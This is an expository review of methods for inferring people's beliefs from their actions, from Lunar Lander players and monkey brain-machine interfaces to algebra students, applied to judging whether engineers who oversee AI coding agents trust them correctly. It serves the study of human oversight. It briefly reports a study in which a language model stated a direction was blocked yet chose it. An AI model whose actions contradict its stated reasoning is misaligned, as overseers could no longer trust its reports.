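It begins with a rule for how people choose. Let Q(s, a) be the value to the person of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows from it. People choose better actions more often, but not always:

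P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum is over all available actions. If two actions have values of 4 and 0, the person picks the better one 98% of the time. If the values are 1 and 0, they pick the better one only 73% of the time.

The values come from what the person expects to happen, through the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

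Here s′ is the next state, R is the reward for getting there, V is the value of being in a state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The equation is "soft" because V counts all the actions instead of only the best one. If two actions have values of 4 and 0, V is 4.02. The equation averages over the next states the person expects, so an action's value depends on their beliefs. Someone who is wrong about where an action leads will give it the wrong value and take it too often or too rarely.

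Suppose a remote-controlled car is one move from a goal worth 4, and the left button would take it there. A person who knows this presses the right button by mistake 1.8% of the time, while a person who thinks the buttons are swapped presses it 98.2% of the time. The second person is therefore 55 times as likely to press the right button. If the goal were worth only 1, the second person would be just 2.7 times as likely to press it, since people make more slips when less is at stake. The strength of the evidence from a button press thus depends on how much the person cares about the goal, so Reddy and colleagues estimate beliefs on training tasks whose rewards they already know. They found that leaving the rewards unknown usually made the right beliefs too difficult to recover.

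In principle, an analyst could try out each possible set of beliefs, calculate the values that follow from it, and see how probable it makes the person's actions. That takes too long when there are many states, so the algorithm adjusts values and beliefs together to minimise

cost = −Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum is large when the current values make the person's actions improbable. In the second sum, δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets how heavily that difference counts. Each training task has its own values because the goals differ, but all tasks share one set of believed dynamics.

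### Why one task is not enough

If the person has only ever pursued one target, the algorithm can explain any action they took by assuming they expected it to lead straight to that target. This explanation fits the recorded actions very well, but we learn nothing about the person from it.

One remedy is to watch the person pursue many different targets. A button pressed on a given square can lead to only one place, so with dozens of targets and four buttons, nobody could consistently believe that every press leads straight to the target. The algorithm therefore has to find beliefs that explain all of the person's presses.

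Another remedy is to rule out far-fetched beliefs in advance. Reddy and colleagues do this by assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce:

believed T(s′ | s, a) = Σ real T(s′ | s, i) × f(i | s, a)

T is the probability of each next state, and the sum runs over the real actions i. The function f gives the probability that someone who chose a would have chosen i if they had known the real dynamics. Under this assumption, a person could think that "up" does what "left" really does, but not that "up" carries them across the whole board.

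Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users who moved around a 49-square grid with their direction buttons scrambled. The recovered beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets increased. The restriction on far-fetched beliefs helped when the buttons were scrambled the same way on every square, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from square to square. In another simulation, the user thought the arrow keys set an object's speed when they really set its acceleration, and the algorithm recovered that belief too.

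In the grid experiment, standard inverse reinforcement learning misidentified what the users with scrambled buttons wanted because it ignored their beliefs. It recovered the users' goals accurately once the researchers supplied the beliefs that their own algorithm had inferred.

### Players who seemed to expect a slower game

The experimenters chose the simulated users' beliefs, so they could easily check the algorithm's answer. Reddy and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which made nine tasks with known goals. Each player attempted each task five times without help.

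Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and estimated how well each accounted for the players' actions. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. The speed that best explained the players' actions was slower than the real one, which is consistent with how often they crashed into the ground, as though they had underestimated gravity.

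The researchers used this result to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, a program worked out where someone with the inferred beliefs would expect the craft to go next, then fired the thrusters that would come closest to taking the craft there in the real game. With this help, players crashed much less often and landed successfully much more often (F(1,11) = 126.3 and 109.6, both p < 0.0001). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

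The players' true beliefs can't be observed, so nobody could check the inferred beliefs against them. Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence for the inferred beliefs. This is fairly weak evidence, because the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. A player who knew the game's speed but reacted late might also look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to work through.

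These differences may not matter for assistance, since the program helps either way. They would matter to anyone who wanted to correct the players' beliefs, because telling a player with slow reactions that the game is fast would change nothing.

The study also provides little information about how the players differed. The researchers based each player's assistance on an estimate from the pooled games of earlier players, and checked afterwards that the player's own games led to the same estimate. An examiner would usually want to know what a particular engineer believes.

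### Errors explained by a monkey's internal model

Reddy and colleagues could see only which keys people pressed. Neuroscientists who record from the brain can see far more of what lies behind a movement, and Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, used this to estimate the internal models of two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys steered a cursor to targets on a screen through a brain-machine interface, which turned the activity of neurons in the motor cortex directly into cursor movements. The interface picked up about 26 signals in one monkey and 39 in the other, each from a neuron or a small group of neurons. The experimenters chose the rule, or mapping, that turned these signals into movement:

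x(t) = A × x(t − 1) + B × u(t) + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the neural activity, and B specifies how strongly and in which direction each neural signal pushes the cursor. A and b are also constants of the mapping. In the analysis, the monkey's internal model has the same form but may have different values for A, B and b.

To estimate those values, Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey keeps predicting where the cursor is and aims straight at the target from there. The monkeys did seem to make such predictions, because their commands pointed most directly at the target from the cursor's current position rather than the position they had last seen, even though what they saw took 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity.

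Both monkeys reached nearly every target, on average in under a second, but the cursor sometimes took a detour. When it did, their neural activity would usually have sent the cursor straight to the target if their internal model had been correct. The mismatch between the internal model and the real mapping explained about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Golub and colleagues calculated this on trials they had not used to estimate the model, so the result doesn't come from fitting noise.

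A simplified case with two signals, u₁ and u₂, shows how a monkey with a mistaken model can still be right most of the time. Suppose the cursor's real speed is 2u₁ + u₂, but the monkey's internal model has it as u₁ + 2u₂, and the monkey wants a speed of 9. If both signals are 3, the speed is 9 under both formulas. If u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 4, the speed is 9 in the internal model but only 6 on the screen.

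Golub and colleagues also tested other explanations. The monkeys could produce commands for the full range of directions, so the errors did not come from being unable to aim in some directions. The researchers also simulated monkeys with a correct internal model and realistic neural noise. The real mapping fitted this simulated activity better than the estimated internal model did, whereas in the real recordings the estimated model fitted better. The estimated models also helped explain errors in speed, although the researchers had assumed nothing about how fast the monkeys meant to go.

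The method stopped working when the researchers gave it only the cursor's movements. In the two-signal case, an observer can't tell from a speed of 6 that the monkey wanted 9, but can work it out from the activity of 1 and 4 after learning the monkey's internal model from other trials. An overseer's approval is like the cursor's speed. A record of which files the engineer opened, and for how long, might play the role of the activity, though nobody has shown that it contains enough information.

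### What happened when the mapping changed

In 36 experiments with one of the monkeys, the experimenters changed the mapping after about 170 successful trials by rotating the directions in which some of the signals pushed the cursor. In 20 of these experiments, they rotated half of the signals by 60 degrees. The monkey's errors rose sharply and then declined. Golub and colleagues tracked the monkey's internal model by repeatedly re-estimating it from the latest 48 trials. The internal model moved towards the new mapping, then back when the experimenters restored the old one.

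Some mismatch between the monkey's model and the changed mapping remained at the end, after an average of 365 successful trials. The timing of the adjustment is approximate because an estimate from 48 trials mixes old and new behaviour just after a change, so even a sudden shift would look gradual.

The internal model had not been improving before the change either, even though mismatch was causing most of the errors. Golub and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare to drive much improvement in a model that was already good enough. By analogy, an engineer whose agent usually succeeds may have little reason to correct a mistaken belief about it, even if that belief explains most of the remaining faults.

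### Learning how a person learns

Repeating the estimate on a moving window shows that a model has changed but not what made it change. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the person's internal model as a state that develops over time, and try to find the rule it follows:

θ(t + 1) = f(θ(0), everything the person has seen and done so far)

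The numbers in θ represent the person's beliefs at time t, such as how strongly a robot arm responds to a command. At each moment the person chooses a nearly optimal action given their current θ, much as in inverse soft Q-learning. The analyst looks for the starting beliefs and learning rule f that make the whole record of actions most probable.

Every change in θ changes which actions are best, so the analyst would have to solve a new planning problem for every moment of the record. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a linear-quadratic simplification. They assume that the person expects the next state to be A × x + B × u, where x is the current state and u the command, and that the penalties for distance from the target and for effort grow with the square of each. The best command is then u = −K × x, and a standard equation gives K directly.

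In the simplest case, x is the arm's distance from the target along a line, A is 1 and the two costs have equal weight. The solution is

K = 1 / (B × P), with P = (1 + √(1 + 4/B²)) / 2

An operator who believes the arm moves as far as commanded (B = 1) has K = 0.62 and, at 10 cm from the target, commands a movement of 6.2 cm. One who believes it moves only half as far (B = 0.5) has K = 0.78 and commands 7.8 cm. If the arm actually moves half as far as commanded and the operator starts by believing it moves the full distance, their commands should grow from 62% to 78% of the remaining distance as they learn. An analyst who knows the costs can infer the operator's current belief from the size of each command relative to the remaining distance.

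Tian and colleagues used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, for the rule f so that they did not have to assume how people learn. They first tried it on simulated learners whose beliefs they knew. A gradient learner adjusts its beliefs a little after every observation, in the direction that makes the observation more probable. A threshold learner does the same but ignores any observation that calls for only a small adjustment. As the network got better at predicting the learners' actions, it also got better at predicting their beliefs, although its training data did not include those beliefs.

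The researchers then had a simulated robot use these predictions to teach the learners how it moved. Both kinds of learner corrected their beliefs faster than they did alone, and in most cases the robot stopped intervening once they had. In the robot-arm task, however, the robot kept correcting the threshold learner because its remaining error was too small to trigger any learning. People may sometimes learn like the threshold learner, since participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues were more likely to revise their estimate of the AI after a bigger surprise.

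### Teaching people to steer a robot arm

Tian and colleagues fitted their network to recordings of 12 people who learned to steer a real robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to visit four points on a table in a diamond pattern while the software biased the arm in one direction. Ten other people then used the arm both with and without teaching, with a different bias each time. While teaching, the robot combined its own command with the person's in equal parts. Early on, it exaggerated the bias, which made it easier to learn.

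With teaching, people's own commands came closer to the best possible ones (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001), but they did not notice the improvement. Teaching had no significant effect on their ratings of how well they performed (p = 0.69) or how well they understood the arm (p = 0.30). If the researchers had relied on these ratings alone, they would have concluded that the teaching had failed. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, with only three attempts of about a minute in each condition, were too short for people to feel a difference.

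Better commands are only indirect evidence of better beliefs. The robot supplied half of every movement, so it also affected where the arm was when the person chose the next command, and some positions may have made a good command easier to choose. The network also describes an average learner, so it can predict that a typical person will have stopped underestimating the bias after a minute, but it can't identify an unusually slow learner in advance. If people plan in a way that the simplification leaves out, such as looking only a moment ahead, the network will account for their actions with wrong estimates of their beliefs, and the robot could then teach them something unintended.

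### Misconceptions in algebra

Teachers also have to infer beliefs from actions, and they often have a good idea of which mistakes to expect. *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012) proposed a way to infer a student's beliefs automatically from the actions they take towards a goal. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) reported two laboratory experiments in which such a model recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment about as accurately as human observers did. This comparison usefully adds to the robot and monkey studies, which had no human judges, but the model and the observers could both have been wrong in some cases.

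*Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) applied the approach to students solving equations. The method interprets each line of working, whereas many educational programs look only at the final answer, and it lets students transform the equation however they like. *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths) gives examples of the mistakes it considers. A student who turns 1 + 3x into 4x, or 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x, has probably misunderstood a rule, while one who turns 1 + 5.9x + 3.2x into 1 + 8.1x has more likely added wrongly.

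The method gives each possible understanding a probability and revises it with Bayes' rule. Suppose one student in ten thinks that the number outside a bracket multiplies only the first term inside. These students expand brackets this way 80% of the time, and other students do so 5% of the time through carelessness. The first time a student writes 3(2 + 5x) as 6 + 5x, the probability that the student has the misconception rises from 10% to 64%. The second time, it rises to 97%.

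A list of possible misconceptions makes this calculation manageable, and a teacher can use the resulting diagnosis to decide what to explain. Rafferty and colleagues used it to choose feedback for each student. But if a student's misconception isn't on the list, the analyst will attribute the student's mistakes to whichever listed one fits best. An examiner could draw up a similar list for overseers, with entries such as "thinks the agent always runs the full test suite", but would need to have seen enough overseers to know what to include.

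### Estimating beliefs and costs together

Most of these methods require knowing what the person is trying to achieve and how much they mind the effort. In the robot-arm calculation, an operator who commands 78% of the remaining distance may believe that the arm responds only half as strongly as it should. But an operator who expects a full response and minds effort only 36% as much as assumed would give exactly the same commands, so the commands alone can't distinguish the two.

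*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced a method for estimating an animal's beliefs and rewards together when the animal sees only part of its surroundings. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended the method to smooth movements in more realistic settings. They call an animal rational but not optimal if it acts as well as it can given a flawed model of the world.

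The method first trains a neural network to act well under any combination of beliefs and rewards the analyst might consider. The analyst then guesses which combination explains a record of the animal's real actions. Because the analyst can't see what the animal perceived, they simulate many possible versions of it. The network gives the probability of the recorded actions in each version, and the analyst keeps adjusting the guess to raise that probability until it stops rising.

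Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a firefly blinks briefly on a virtual plain and the player has to travel to where it was. There are no landmarks, so the player must judge their position from how fast the ground seems to move. They can fail because they misunderstand how the controls work or because they have lost track of where they are. The first error resembles a wrong belief about what an AI tends to do, and the second resembles a wrong belief about what it has just done. The method recovered the right parameters from 500 attempts, but the player was simulated and acted rationally on its beliefs, as the method assumes.

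Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen (2022) applied a related method to people in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. Three participants had used a mouse to follow a blob that moved at random across a screen. Straub and colleagues estimated how clearly each person saw the blob, how unsteady their hand was, how much they minded the effort, and how they thought the blob moved. Beliefs and effort can affect tracking differently. Someone who wants to save effort lags further behind the blob, while someone who wrongly expects it to keep moving in the same direction may overshoot when it turns.

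Two of the three people moved as though the blob had a tendency to keep going, which it did not. The model that allowed for mistaken beliefs predicted all three people's movements best. In a second set of data, in which people followed a target with a finger, it did best for two out of three. A model with correct beliefs fitted the third person's movements better, so the method doesn't find a mistaken belief in everybody. Straub and colleagues had no separate measure of what people thought about the blob, so the explanation that best predicts their movements may still be wrong.

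### What the methods need and how much they recover

The methods differ in what the analyst must already know, how much they recover, and whether they let a person's beliefs change:

| Method | What the analyst must know | What it recovers | Can beliefs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse soft Q-learning | The real dynamics and the goals of the training tasks | About seven numbers at most in tasks with continuous movement | No |
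| Internal model estimation | The real mapping, the target and the neural activity | About 60 to 85 numbers | Only by repeating the estimate on later trials |
| Inference of learning dynamics | The person's goal and costs | Up to four numbers at each moment, and a rule for how they change | Yes |
| Diagnosis of misconceptions | A list of possible misunderstandings | A probability for each | No, one diagnosis for each set of solutions |
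| Inverse rational control | The real state of the world and the general form of the task | Rewards, dynamics and sensory noise together | Beliefs about the current state can, but beliefs about the dynamics can't |

Golub and colleagues recovered the most about an individual because they recorded dozens of neural signals roughly 30 times a second. Records of ordinary behaviour can support much larger models if they come from enough people. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million trips to estimate the route preferences of Google Maps users, with 360 million parameters. But that project estimated travellers' preferences rather than their beliefs, and it pooled trips from many people. The record of a single overseer would be closer in size to the 45 landings each player made in Lunar Lander.

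For an overseer, the AI's actual success rate on each kind of task corresponds to the real dynamics. An examiner can estimate the overseer's beliefs without knowing these rates, but can't tell whether the beliefs are mistaken. After an AI update, the examiner may have to learn the new rates at the same time as the overseer.

A method that tracks beliefs after a sudden change would be especially useful at that point. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* describes one for rats choosing between two options whose chances of reward changed abruptly. The rats adapted slowly. The researchers used only the rats' choices to estimate what chance of reward each rat expected, how confident it was, and how strongly curiosity influenced it. They could confirm these estimates only on artificial data. Including curiosity makes sense because an animal may try an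 option to learn about it rather than because it expects a reward. An engineer may likewise review a change to see whether the agent has improved, and an algorithm that ignores this motive would take the review as a sign of distrust.

### New methods and a challenge to the shared idea

Some recent work tracks changes in an animal's goals rather than its beliefs. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, inferred how mice switched goals while hunting crickets and how other mice's goals changed as they learned a maze. Distinguishing goals from beliefs could help an examiner, since an engineer who reviews an agent's work more this month may have new priorities but the same view of the agent.

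*AutoToM* (2025) replaces most of the mathematics with a language model. It describes a person's goal and belief in words, then asks the language model whether an action would be likely given them. This could extend the approach to situations that nobody can write down as equations, including much of what overseers do. But the estimate then depends on the language model's assumptions about how people act on their beliefs. The instructions tell it to treat any action that does not match the belief as very unlikely, unless the person's goal is to hinder others.

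A more modest question is whether any beliefs could justify what someone did. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, answer it for cases where the analyst knows the person's preferences but can't see their information. They prove that no beliefs can justify a sequence of actions exactly when some single alternative would have left the person better off whatever information they had.

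Someone who pays 6 for a bet that pays 10 if it rains on Saturday, and 6 for a bet that pays 10 if it doesn't, will certainly lose 2. No belief about the weather can justify buying both bets at the same moment, because buying neither would have been better whether or not it rained. But if they bought one on Monday and the other on Thursday, each purchase may have been sensible at the time, because the forecast could have changed in between. An overseer gets new information about an AI all the time, so a test that looks for decisions no belief could explain would probably find few.

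The methods that recover beliefs all assume that people act on them, at least approximately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a reason to test that assumption, although it studied a language model rather than a person. It analysed 3,194 decisions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made while moving through a simple grid. In three cases it describes, the model's output correctly stated that a direction was blocked, but the model chose that direction anyway. An analyst who had only the moves would have inferred that the model had missed the wall.

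If an engineer skips a review because of a deadline, an algorithm that doesn't account for the deadline would infer that the engineer trusts the agent too much.

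## What an overseer's actions can and cannot reveal

How far wrong such an inference can go depends on what the analyst assumes about the engineer. Suppose an engineer could have reviewed 20 of the coding agent's changes and skipped 18 of them. To get from this record to a belief, the analyst needs a rule for how people choose. The rule behind inverse soft Q-learning, applied to two options, gives

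P(skip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × (c − L × e)))

Here c is the burden of a review on the engineer, L is the loss from a missed error, and e is the error rate the engineer expects, so L × e is the loss they expect from skipping. The 4 sets how consistently the engineer picks the better option. For example, when skipping is better by 0.5, they skip 88% of the time.

### What 18 skipped reviews could mean

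An engineer who skips 90% of reviews must expect skipping to be better than reviewing by 0.55, since 4 × 0.55 = 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9 to 1. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a missed error as a loss of 20, the engineer expects to lose 0.45 by skipping. The engineer therefore believes the AI has an error rate of 2.3%, or an accuracy of 97.7%. If a review counts as a loss of 2, the same skip rate implies an expected loss of 1.45 and a believed accuracy of 92.7%.

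The agent is right 90% of the time. An engineer who believes the rate is 97.7% has a mistaken model and loses 2 per skipped review to save 1. The other engineer may have an accurate model but be tired, so that each review takes twice the effort. Skipping and reviewing then both lose 2, so telling this engineer the true rate would not improve their decisions.

Twenty decisions are also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the skip rate runs from about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to believed accuracies between 96.1% and 99.4% if a review costs 1. A longer record would narrow that range, but the analyst still could not tell from it whether a review costs 1 or 2.

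An analyst who assumes the engineer's beliefs are correct will instead misjudge how much the engineer cares about missed errors. With a true error rate of 10%, an expected loss of 0.45 implies that the engineer assigns a loss of 4.5 to a missed error, rather than 20, so the analyst mistakes overconfidence for carelessness. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves something out, the preferences it estimates can reflect people's beliefs and constraints.

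The formula also assumes that a review finds every error. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident when they missed silent defects, and some misinterpreted visible evidence of a defect. An engineer who runs a quick generic check on every change appears in the log as someone who reviews everything. The formula would then count that engineer as distrustful, even if they were quite sure that the agent was right.

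### Changing the stakes

The overconfident engineer and the tired one behave alike when a missed error costs 20, but the formula predicts that they will behave differently at other stakes:

| Loss from a missed error | Skips if a review costs 1 and believed accuracy is 97.7% | Skips if a review costs 2 and believed accuracy is 92.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 99% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 60% | 3% |
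| 100 | 1% | 0% |

When the loss is 40, a few decisions can help distinguish the tired engineer from the overconfident one. The tired engineer would review all five changes about 87% of the time, and the overconfident one would do so about 1% of the time.

The examiner has to raise the stakes without changing the task. The same kind of database change might go to a test server on some days and to the customers' system on others. If the customers' system also gets the harder changes, the engineer will expect more errors there, and the comparison will no longer isolate the effort of a review.

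Varying the loss from a missed error, L, still doesn't reveal how consistently people choose. Suppose a third engineer has a consistency of 2 instead of 4, puts the burden of a review at 2, and believes the agent is right 95.5% of the time. This engineer skips reviews exactly as often as the overconfident one at every value of L, because halving the consistency cancels out doubling both the burden and the expected error rate. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes the general problem that larger rewards and noisier choices can offset each other.

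To tell these two apart, the examiner has to change the cost of a review by a known amount. Suppose the company pays a bonus worth 0.5 for each review. With a loss of 20 per missed error, the overconfident engineer's skip rate falls from 90% to 55%, while the less consistent engineer's falls from 90% to only 77%.

### Why behaviour can't settle both goals and rationality

Changing the stakes works here because the analyst has already assumed how engineers weigh them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes the person's biases and false beliefs, so an overseer's model of an AI is part of it.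 The observer knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever the person wants. The engineer who skips routine edits and reads database changes may want working software and have sensible beliefs about the agent. They may also want nothing and follow a fixed habit, or enjoy exactly these actions for their own sake. They may even want broken software and be so irrational that they always choose the actions that serve this goal worst.

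Watching the engineer in more situations doesn't eliminate any of these explanations, because the habit can include what the engineer does at every level of stakes. In the problem of the two engineers, by contrast, one more observation at the right level was enough.

An analyst can't determine what a person wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any program that describes a sensible pair can also generate the person's policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into a fixed habit with no goal. The program for the habit is therefore nearly as short as the shortest explanation. A few more lines can also reverse both the goals and the planner, so the analyst can't even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the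 opposite.

The paper also argues that the sensible explanation is much longer than the one based on habit, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. This claim is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a reasonable programming language. But the proven results are enough to show that preferring simple explanations won't reliably pick out the sensible one.

People judge each other's beliefs and goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. They call these normative assumptions. Such assumptions can differ between observers. In research Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two examiners reading the same log could likewise disagree about an engineer's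 beliefs or goals.

The theorem means that an examiner needs information from outside the log, but this is manageable. The examiner can safely assume that most engineers don't want to break the software. The examiner can also learn about deadlines and pay from the company, and ask the engineers how tired they are.

### Which assumptions help

Economists call this a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data can single out one explanation of a person's behaviour. In an example from Rawat and Rust, a person faces ten possible situations and has two actions to choose from. Observing their behaviour gives ten choice probabilities, one for each situation, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the preferences and beliefs that might explain it.

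Knowing a person's goal removes many of the unknowns in inferring their beliefs from their actions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated how professional tennis players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers could assume that servers want to win the game, and they also restricted the form the beliefs could take. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. An examiner could similarly make the goal known by using an exercise with explicit points, like the assembly-line game CAJA.

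Another common assumption, rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This makes preferences easier to estimate, but it can't help detect a mistaken model because it rules one out from the start. Rawat and Rust point out that methods make this assumption implicitly when they learn preferences directly from recorded transitions, without estimating how the environment works.

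Even when an overseer's beliefs are correct, their behaviour doesn't fully reveal their preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a whole family of reward functions fits the same behaviour, however rich the data. For example, adding a reward of 3 for opening a file and a penalty of 3 for closing it wouldn't change which files someone opens, if they close every file they open and don't mind the order of the reward and penalty. These reward functions can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, so an explanation that fitted an engineer's behaviour perfectly before an AI update could fail after it.

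Observing people in two sufficiently different environments can help for the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this identifies an agent's rewards up to a constant. The proof concerns an agent that knows how each environment works, so it doesn't cover an engineer who hasn't noticed that an AI update changed the environment and is still acting on beliefs about the old one.

Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. In simulations with five kinds of bias, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that learning a model of the person recovered more useful rewards than assuming the person was either perfectly rational or rational except for random errors. Each assumption worked badly when it was wrong about whether the simulated person made random errors.

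The assumptions don't have to be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found in simulations that small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred rewards if the model met certain conditions. In the review example, if a review costs 1.1 and the analyst assumes 1, the inferred accuracy is off by only half a percentage point. Doubling the cost shifts it by five points, which is enough to move the engineer across the 95% threshold.

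Some actions are also attempts to influence the AI. In *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, Peltola modelled users who plan their feedback to steer a system, based on a simplified idea of how it learns. For example, an engineer might reject a sound change because they want to teach the agent the company's coding style. The engineer would look distrustful to an analyst who overlooked that purpose.

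### Recovering values from mistaken evaluations

Lang and Forré instead ask what an analyst could learn about an evaluator's values if the analyst already knew the evaluator's beliefs. As in their ball-grasping example, the evaluator's score combines the evaluator's values with the strengths the evaluator believes an episode's features have. The true score combines the same values with the features' actual strengths. Lang and Forré call the assignment of actual strengths to episodes the ontology, and the assignment of believed strengths to observations the feature beliefs. An analyst who knows both can try to infer the values from the evaluator's scores and then calculate the true scores.

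In one of their examples, an evaluator who cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity scores four pieces of code. One contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Suppose the evaluator values a vulnerability at −10 and validity at 3. They believe this code is valid and has no vulnerability, so they give it 3, although its true score is −7. Since the evaluator sees no vulnerability in any of the four pieces, an analyst can't tell from the scores what they think of vulnerabilities. The analyst could even conclude that the evaluator likes them, and an AI trained on that conclusion would learn to write insecure code.

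Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. If that code is otherwise just valid, it scores −7, and subtracting the earlier 3 gives −10 as the value the evaluator places on a vulnerability. The analyst can then also correct the score of the code with the missed vulnerability, provided they know the evaluator missed it.

### Ambiguity and completeness

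The remaining ambiguity consists of all the changes to the true scores that would be consistent with the scores the evaluator gave. In Lang and Forré's notation,

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

E turns values into given scores, Λ turns values into true scores, and V is the set of values that the analyst considers possible. The kernel, ker(E), contains the changes in values that leave every given score the same. Changing the value of a vulnerability was in ker(E) until the fifth piece of code arrived. A belief model is complete if no change in ker(E) would alter a true score. When any values are possible, the model is complete exactly when the actual features of every episode are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in various observations.

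Lang and Forré give an example of a robot hand on a two-by-two grid. The hand starts diagonally opposite a button and takes three actions, each either a step or a press. A press is worth 1 if the hand is on the button and 0 otherwise. The evaluator watches from below and can see which column the hand is in and when it presses, but not which row it is in.

An analyst who knows that only presses can matter can recover the evaluator's values from three episodes. In the first, the hand presses at once. It must be diagonal to the button, so the evaluator gives 0. In the second, the hand moves into the button's column and then presses. It must be next to the button, and the evaluator again gives 0. In the third, the hand moves into the column, does something that the evaluator can't see, and then presses.

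The hidden action was either a step onto the button or one of two steps into a wall, which leave the hand where it was. An evaluator who considers all three actions equally likely believes there is a one in three chance that the hand is on the button, and scores the episode 1/3. This score is wrong, because the episode is really worth either 0 or 1. But an analyst who knows what the evaluator believes can multiply the score by 3 to recover the correct value of a press on the button.

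The analyst also has to assume that the evaluator doesn't care how the scene is oriented. Otherwise, a button press might be worth 2 in the upper row and 0 in the lower one, and the scores would be the same because the evaluator can't tell the rows apart.

### Covering a belief model

In practice, an analyst will rarely know exactly how an evaluator thinks. The evaluator in the grid example distinguishes only three arrangements: the hand on the button, next to it or diagonal to it. The analyst might use a more detailed model with all 16 possible positions of hand and button. Lang and Forré say that the analyst's model covers the evaluator's if it can reproduce every combination of true and given scores that the evaluator's model can produce.

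A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own model, but if it leaves none, the analyst still recovers the true scores. The model with 16 arrangements covers the evaluator's model whether or not the analyst assumes orientation is irrelevant, but it eliminates ambiguity only with that assumption. A broader model is thus more likely to cover the evaluator's thinking, but it may leave too much ambiguity to be useful.

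Lang and Forré's preliminary proposal for finding a covering model is to adapt a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to mimic human evaluators, then use its internal representations as the features and beliefs. They have not tested it on people. The theory also assumes that evaluators can give exact numerical scores, although an appendix extends it to choices between options.

In this work, the analyst supplies the evaluator's beliefs, or a model that covers them, and infers the evaluator's values. This does not detect an error in a live overseer. Finding a mistaken belief would require inferring unknown beliefs from known values, and one score is seldom enough for that. Suppose the evaluator is known to weight vulnerability at −10 and validity at 3. A score of 3 for the insecure code then fits an evaluator who sees no vulnerability and a validity of 1, but it also fits one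 who sees a slight vulnerability of 0.3 and a validity of 2, since −10 × 0.3 + 3 × 2 = 3.

### Knowing how the AI really behaves

Before calling an overseer's belief mistaken, an examiner needs to measure the agent's actual reliability, which can take more work than measuring the belief. If the agent is right 93% of the time, the examiner has to audit about 600 changes carefully to get a margin of error of two points and so establish that the rate is below 95%. The examiner needs a separate figure for each kind of change.

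The people who use an agent may also disagree about what counts as right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people verify an agent's work and found that users' criteria for correctness were subjective and changed. Suppose an engineer predicts that a code change will fail, and it passes every test but breaks an unwritten style rule. Whether the prediction was wrong depends on what counts as failure, which the examiner and the engineer should have agreed on beforehand.

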